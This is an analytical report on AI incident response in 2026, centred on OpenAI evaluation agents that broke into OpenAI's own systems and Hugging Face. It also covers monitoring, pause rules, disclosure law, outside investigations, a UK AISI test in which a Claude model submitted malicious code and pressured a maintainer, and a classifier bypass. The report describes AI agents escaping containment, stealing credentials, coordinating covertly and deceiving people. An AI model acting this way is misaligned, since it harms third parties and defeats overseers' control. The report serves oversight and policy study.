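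OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on Tuesday 7 July. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify who approved this or what checks the rebuilt service had to pass first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service had failed on 6 July, which would have reassured anyone watching. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board later that day.

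The restart is the hardest decision to defend of those made before the breach. On 27 June the responders had an ambiguous alert, but by 7 July OpenAI had proof that agents in this evaluation had taken over one of its systems. It had fixed the flaw without establishing why the agents looked for one. Delaying the restart by a week would have set back the test results by a week. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended a separate process for approving a return to service, and even an informal version might have led OpenAI to consider the June and July findings together.

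### Hugging Face detects the intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity there. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containment and was reconstructing what had happened when OpenAI got in touch about its own findings.

To reconstruct the intrusion, Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an openly downloadable model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, this produced a timeline of about 17,600 events and kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. The intruder had gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems and could have changed private source code. Hugging Face closed the routes the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials.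 It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it. Its post described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face could cancel passwords and block access, but it could not shut down agents running on another company's machines. OpenAI could have shut them down at any moment but did not know that they had broken in.

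OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had recently caught its agents taking over an internal service, and in its account it does not mention checking at this stage whether they might also be responsible for the break-in. An incident plan could require a developer to check its running tests on the same day that a business connected to it reports an attack by an unknown AI agent.

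### From OpenAI's alert to the last shutdown

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come on weekends. The new alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

The agents kept going while staff investigated, and they were still gaining access almost five hours after the alert. At 14:43 they were reading the first of 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. OpenAI says it stopped the active ExploitGym runs "shortly after investigating the initial alert" but gives no time.

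In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 message-board repositories. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and called the company to warn it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had not realised the two incidents were connected until that conversation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut research systems' access to the network. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

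Neither company could easily have made the link alone. One security team called the other with a routine warning about exposed passwords, and the call succeeded because both sides compared details before either had a full explanation. A developer whose lawyers insisted on approving every outside contact might have taken days longer. OpenAI does not say who authorised the call.

Stopping the research model took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. A day later it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic.

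That was nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in. By then the teams were reporting regularly to executives, so a lack of authority is unlikely to explain the delay. Researchers constantly copy and adapt models, so a responder who orders a halt needs an up-to-date list of every copy.

### Missing information

Missing information fully explains why OpenAI did not stop the test between 11 and 18 July. Nobody there knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and Forlini notes that the monitoring systems had failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not use that software on these tests.

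It explains the earlier decisions less well. On 27 June the responders knew most of the important facts. On 5 July the company still had those facts, but the leaders did not know them. More monitoring would not have fixed that, but a shared incident log might have if someone had been responsible for checking whether new incidents resembled old ones. In the incident command system, the planning chief would do that job.

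The responders may also have lacked the right expertise. OpenAI says this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer might see unauthorised messages between agents as a minor oddity in a hacking test, while a researcher who studies how models come to ignore their instructions might find them more alarming than the network activity that set off the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone consulted such a researcher on 27 June.

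OpenAI has been a little inconsistent about how much it should have noticed. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it writes that they "should have". The blog post's wording is more critical and, given what the responders knew on 27 June, more accurate.

### Unclear authority

OpenAI's staff could stop services and evaluation runs, and someone at the company had the authority to halt a model. Staff took a shared service offline on 5 July and ended the evaluation runs after the alert of 19 July. In a separate case, according to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI halted access to another internal model that kept looking for ways past its restrictions during a limited trial, then restored access on restricted terms after adding new tests.

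It is less clear whether the on-call staff had that authority on 27 June. The word "advised" suggests that they gave an opinion to someone else, perhaps the researchers who owned the evaluation. OpenAI's account doesn't identify who received the advice or whether that person could have overruled it. But since the staff saw no need for a halt, the limits of their authority weren't tested and made no difference that day.

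Authority probably mattered more at the restart. Among its reforms, OpenAI promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". Companies make such promises after most incidents, so this one is weak evidence that the old rules were unclear. But it fits the account of 7 July, when the evaluations resumed, which does not mention anyone approving the restart.

### Pressure to continue

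Some outsiders suspected that OpenAI was using the incident to show off its models, but The Information reported in July that multiple people there described the company as shocked and unsettled. Their accounts concern the mood after the discovery and don't establish whether anyone had pressed the on-call staff to keep the evaluation running.

OpenAI said little in public while it investigated. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was unprecedented and marked "an important moment for AI safety", and promised a technical report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it at a round table on 23 July. In August, Sam Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

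By then OpenAI had backed this up by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since it had also found that its unreleased Astra model posed a critical cybersecurity risk. These actions show what OpenAI's leaders would do in August, when the incident was in the headlines, but they are weaker evidence of what an engineer on a Saturday in June thought the leaders wanted.

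Pressure to keep a test running can affect decisions even when nobody gives an order. Ending a long evaluation wastes the computing power it has already used and annoys colleagues waiting for the results. The quick restart on 7 July is consistent with such pressure, but also with an honest belief that the rebuild had solved the problem. Internal messages could settle the question. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

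On the public evidence, the responders on 27 June most likely misjudged facts they already had. The restart seems to have happened because they didn't pass on what they had learned and no restart conditions were strict enough to make up for that. Pressure may have contributed to both the misjudgment and the restart, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

### The default-to-pause rule

Since August, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims for its monitoring software to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Alerts for the most severe events, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment.

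Under this default-to-pause rule, activity stops unless responders can show within a fixed time that an alarm is false. The burden of proof, which apparently used to fall on whoever wanted to stop, now falls on whoever wants to continue. The rule also protects junior engineers, who can pause a project that an executive favours without having to prove that anything is wrong.

In the freight case, the developer's engineer would have until 2:30 a.m. to confirm that the accountant had shared the password. The accountant is asleep, so the engineer would probably fail and would then pause the agent. The freight company would lose a night's invoices even if the alarm was false, which seems a fair trade for protecting its payments database.

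Under the two time limits, a severe signal could take half an hour to reach staff and another half-hour to lead to a pause. The rule might still have helped a lot on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had paged the teams at once, their half-hour would have ended at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. But agents from several evaluation runs were active that day, so pausing only one run might not have been enough. OpenAI is also developing a tool that lets responders halt every evaluation of a given type.

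It is harder to tell whether the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The alert correctly reported that the agents were probing the network, but the responders judged this acceptable in a hacking evaluation. Under the new rule, they might have marked the alert as a false positive for the same reason. OpenAI also describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a conventional security tool.

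A list of behaviours that always require a pause would largely spare on-call staff from having to judge how worrying each one is. OpenAI is developing severity levels whose triggers include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. The message board was unauthorised coordination, whatever the agents were using it for, so staff would have had to pause the test if such coordination had been on a list of this kind.

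OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. In the longer run, OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. A false alarm would then interrupt someone's experiment, which matters less if staff can resume the work from a saved copy.

### Whether a page would have come in time

OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed disclosure of secrets from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. With a day's warning, responders would have had plenty of time to cut off the agents' internet access or end the evaluation.

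The estimate is probably somewhat generous. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A monitor tuned like this should do well on the same incident but might miss agents that behave differently. The page would also have had to lead to a pause, which the alert of 27 June did not.

On 9 July the agents also took over an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. OpenAI doesn't say when the hypothetical page would have gone out, so it is unclear whether responders could have prevented this takeover too.

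### Who decides under the revised plan

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It will specify which teams must join a response and clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, order other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. These powers do not include rolling back to an earlier model, which matters less in an internal test than in a product.

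The list is the right one, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it. But in August OpenAI was still only planning to clarify these rights, and the list did not identify the jobs that would hold them. The company had told staff when to pause but had not yet told the public who would settle a disagreement over whether the alarm was false. A strict reading of the rule suggests that if the research team is sure the alarm is false and the security team isn't, they should pause because the matter isn't settled.

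Restarts need a separate approval rule, because no default applies once the activity has stopped. OpenAI now decides on each research workload individually, subject to network restrictions, monitoring and review. After the July incident, it did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume. If OpenAI had done the same on 7 July, someone would have had to explain why it was safe to run ExploitGym again.

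### The first known test of the new rules

On 20 September, another Sunday, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI published an incident report, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the response times. The table lists these times alongside the rules from August.

| Step | What OpenAI described in August | What happened on 20 September |
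| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify staff | Aim of 30 minutes from concerning activity | Alert within 15 minutes |
| Answer the alert | Staff on call at any hour for severe alerts; no published time limit | A person acknowledged it 3 minutes later |
| Pause | Expected if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later |
| Stop automatically | Planned for alerts that nobody answers | The automatic shutdown failed |

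Detection worked better than OpenAI had promised, but the process for stopping the run worked much worse. If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule, the run continued for roughly two hours after it should have ended. TechSpot doesn't explain why the person who acknowledged the alert did not end the run immediately. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, the automation did some harm, because without it they would have known they had to stop the run themselves. Responders should have to confirm that an activity has stopped before they can close an alert.

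On Friday 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. According to TechSpot, it also paused evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape five days earlier. Five days is too long for an emergency measure, so the pause was probably a decision by the company's leaders and not a use of the 30-minute rule.

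OpenAI set stricter terms for restarting than it seems to have applied in July. It would first validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to break the safeguards. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. The company told Condon that it expected to pause again in future and that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but it did not say who had to be confident.

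## Who may tell outsiders about an incident

The responders who telephoned Hugging Face on 20 July 2026 had one useful fact to report, that OpenAI's agents had stored some of Hugging Face's credentials. That was enough for a warning but not for a sensible press release. Outsiders need different facts at different times, so a single rule about who may speak for the company will be too strict for some audiences and too loose for others.

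### Four audiences

Affected parties are the people and organisations whose systems, data or money are at risk. In the freight case they are the twelve customers whose agents used unexplained passwords. Each needs to know, within minutes if possible, which account the agent used and how to block it. They can wait to hear why the model did it. If a warning is mistaken, the customer only loses some sleep and changes a password unnecessarily, so the incident commander should be able to send one without asking anybody. Some affected parties may not be the developer's customers, which makes them harder to reach at a weekend. OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

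Regulators have to judge whether other people are in danger and whether to use their legal powers, so they need to know which model was involved, what harm it did and whether the harm is continuing. They can work from a preliminary account as long as the company corrects it. Whoever reports to them has to know which laws apply, so the job suits an on-call compliance lawyer, with a deputy who can file the report if the lawyer doesn't answer.

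Outside evaluators need much more material: transcripts, access to the model, and conversations with the staff who ran it. They can start after the emergency is over, as long as nobody has deleted the records. OpenAI's responders wiped a message board without knowing what it was, so the order to preserve evidence has to come on the first day.

The public first wants to know whether the incident puts them at risk, and later whether to trust the company with its next model. A company can answer in stages, as OpenAI did when it acknowledged its role on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August. It might be reasonable to require the chief executive's approval for the long report, but a short notice shouldn't have to wait for it.

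### When to wait and when to speak

The best reason to delay an announcement is an unfixed software flaw. On 6 July OpenAI privately told a software maker about the flaw its agents had used to take over an internal service. Announcing it publicly that day would have helped attackers target other users of the same software. Security researchers commonly give a maker about 90 days to release a fix before they publish. But an unfixed flaw only justifies withholding the technical details, since a victim can cancel a password without learning how an agent obtained it.

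Early findings are also often wrong, and a company that names the wrong culprit may do damage. Hugging Face avoided this risk by disclosing the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, so nobody could have given a complete explanation when Hugging Face made its disclosure.

Legal exposure is a weaker reason, at least from the victims' point of view. Plaintiffs do quote companies' admissions, as they did with OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o, so lawyers have good reason to advise saying little. Investigators may also ask for silence while they look for a suspect. But concealment is also legally risky. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a 2016 breach that exposed data on about 57 million people. Uber had paid the hackers $100,000 and had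 them sign non-disclosure agreements. Engineers whose managers want an incident kept quiet should know about this case.

The case for telling people quickly is strongest for affected parties, because a stolen password stays dangerous until its owner changes it. It is weaker for evaluators, who would mostly get in the way during the first few hours.

### Legal deadlines

Three laws, in California, New York and the European Union, set out what a frontier developer must report. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version is much closer to California's law than the original bill was. The EU's AI Act requires reporting, and a voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines for the companies that sign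 it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since 1 January | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August |
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Much the same list | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
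| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
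| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules requires a developer to warn an organisation harmed by its model. Other laws may. European data protection law, for instance, requires a company to tell people if a breach of their personal data puts them at high risk. The freight company would have to rely mainly on its contract.

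The thresholds are high, too. In the freight case, an agent used an accountant's password but caused no deaths, so the incident would almost certainly fall outside SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because California's deception trigger excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but presumably not hacking of OpenAI, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies.

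Even if all three sets of rules had applied, they would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement. Their deadlines are counted from when the developer discovers the incident or the model's part in it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and went public on 21 July. New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the European code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. The delay came before the discovery, when no deadline had been set, and a developer that monitors its models badly can go indefinitely without triggering one.

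Reports to regulators don't necessarily reach anyone else. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, aggregated summaries, starting in 2027. This confidentiality should make companies more candid with the state, but it also prevents other developers from using the reports to learn what to look for in their own systems.

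### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's public announcement gave other developers something to look for. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three intrusions, then a fourth. This is roughly one incident for every 35,000 transcripts, so staff who read a few hundred at random would probably have missed all of them.

The later addition is a small argument for publishing early and correcting afterwards, since waiting for the final count would have delayed three warnings to include a fourth. The search is also good evidence that disclosure helps people other than the immediate victims. OpenAI bore the embarrassment, while much of the benefit went to a competitor and to organisations it had never dealt with. A company weighing only its own interests would therefore disclose too little.

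Some OpenAI staff seem to have known that the July break-in was not an isolated case. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an employee who had told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The letter may have led OpenAI to publish sooner, although a framework with six finished reports probably took more than a week to prepare. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it without breaking any law.

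### The METR and Redwood investigation

Outsiders need a company's records to check its account of an incident. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the terms of access and invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the conditions they worked under.

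The three worked at OpenAI for six days. They had planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. Their first private report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. After their second report pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the return visits also show that the two days originally planned would have established little.

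The investigation formally covered events from 26 June, not from 7 July as Fortune reported, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation process and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims, so nobody outside the company has published an independent check of why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

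OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the work. The investigators negotiated wording to describe what was missing, and they state at the start of their report that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

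METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments and valued that use at about $400,000. An evaluator that needs so much computing power can't easily do the work without the company's goodwill.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their worry was reasonable, since evaluators who depend on invitations risk losing future access. A federal body that could compel documents and testimony would remove this problem. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams proposed such a body, which would work with groups such as METR. The experts noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

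### METR's call for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before its staff first arrived at OpenAI, METR had explained what it thought a proper investigation required, according to METR's *Updates*. It wanted developers to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. It had already documented 44 incidents in a May report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

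According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggested ablations of the training data for the most thorough investigation. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested narrower early ones to give the public the basic facts sooner.

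By that standard, the work at OpenAI was one of the narrower investigations. It gives a detailed account of what the agents did, but the investigators could not determine the root cause because training incidents and planned fixes were out of scope. A developer that wants to restore a model needs those answers. If it plans to rely on an outside investigation for them, it should agree on the scope before an incident, while nobody knows which questions will be embarrassing.

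### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees usually know the most about an incident, but they risk their jobs if they tell an outsider too much. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the dispute.

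OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An AI developer has secrets worth protecting, including unpatched flaws and details that could help someone steal a model, and it can't let each employee decide which to share.

The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

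Both sides could be partly right. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it a document that the permission doesn't cover, and a company can enforce a valid rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who weren't working on safety. Whatever the answer, other employees now have good reason to hesitate before calling an evaluator.

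SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if they have reasonable cause. This protection doesn't extend to reports made to outside nonprofits, so a researcher who takes the same evidence to METR without permission can't count on it, even if METR would understand the evidence better than the attorney general's staff.

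### What embedded assessors may publish

Such conversations could become routine with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company under agreed rules on access and publication. Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The two companies then announced rather different arrangements.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a six-person METR team this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Anthropic, 2026; Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

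A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo and Transluce have explained their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
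| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six people, "employee-like" | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Redactions | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
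| May the assessor disclose their effect? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notable limit | Redactions can cover most of the key evidence | Nothing learned from staff without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

A developer's right to redact can remove much of the evidence behind an evaluator's public conclusions. In METR's first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account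 of what that evidence implies.

Transluce's restriction matters more for incidents. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype. If Transluce discovered something similar in an internal prototype during its pilot, it could not publish results about that model under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears unresolved disputes over access and redactions. This is a real check within OpenAI, but it would help an affected company only if the committee or OpenAI's management passed the warning on.

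According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential.

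Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

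OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had made the same point about standards in September. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

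Still, the missing messages are a serious gap for anyone investigating an incident. Staff probably argued about the alert of 27 June in writing, and an assessor who can't read that discussion would have trouble finding out whether anyone wanted to stop the test. An approved list also works badly for the engineer who most needs it, the one who thinks her manager is making a mistake, because she would need the company's permission to raise her doubts about the company.

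The delays that OpenAI can request are easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which had found several new weaknesses. An agent or an attacker could have exploited these before OpenAI repaired them. A waiting period should cover reports of that kind but not urgent warnings. If an assessor finds that a model holds another company's passwords, the agreement should let her make sure someone calls that company the same day.

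### Two accounts of one incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was accountable for an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026, while the institute was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

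Both organisations published investigations in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute describes replaying the scenario with changes. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, though it often said such an attack would be harmful when researchers asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real use.

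In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic reports that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, conditions it could have used to blame the institute. It also calls its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Neither organisation was neutral, since one had set up the test and the other had trained the model. But their interests differed and each knew the other could contradict it in public, so their two accounts together are more reliable than a report from either alone. This check required no outside investigator, and it was possible because both organisations had evidence about the same event. OpenAI and Hugging Face also had such evidence in July, but most victims of an AI incident won't.

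The maintainer needed a warning well before October. A tester usually sees the logs first, while the developer may be better able to explain the model's actions. They should therefore agree before a test starts which of them will warn any outsider the model reaches, and the tester should do it if there is any doubt.

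## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic first, and then Amazon's chief executive told the US government. By the next night, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

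### From Amazon's test to the White House

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software, could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity help. In the worst case, a way past the classifiers would give the public the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing.

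On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned his researchers' finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that every company's frontier models worried him. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning.

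Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud business, so a withdrawal would cost it money, but it could also benefit because it develops competing models. The investment makes it less likely that Amazon exaggerated the problem to hurt Anthropic. Jassy may not have expected his warning to lead to a worldwide halt.

### The 90-minute deadline

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of the calls. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that the company offered them other senior leaders, and that he was on the phone within an hour and a quarter. Officials said they had been told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called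 "absolutely false". Anthropic's policy reserves deployment decisions for Amodei and one other officer, so a deputy like the one in FEMA's sample letter might have shortened this delay.

In three calls, officials urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to anything. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

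Reports disagree about when the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Axios quotes an Anthropic source who says the demand came in a 1 p.m. call, which would put the deadline at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who also places the demand in the first call. But Tech Brew's *A not so fabled hitch* counts the 90 minutes from the letter's arrival, which would make the deadline 6:51 p.m. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* also links the demand to the letter.

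The 1 p.m. version is better supported because it comes from people who described the call itself. Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately, which is inconsistent with a 90-minute grace period. If the deadline had been 6:51, Anthropic would have missed it by about three hours, and its critics in the administration would presumably have mentioned that.

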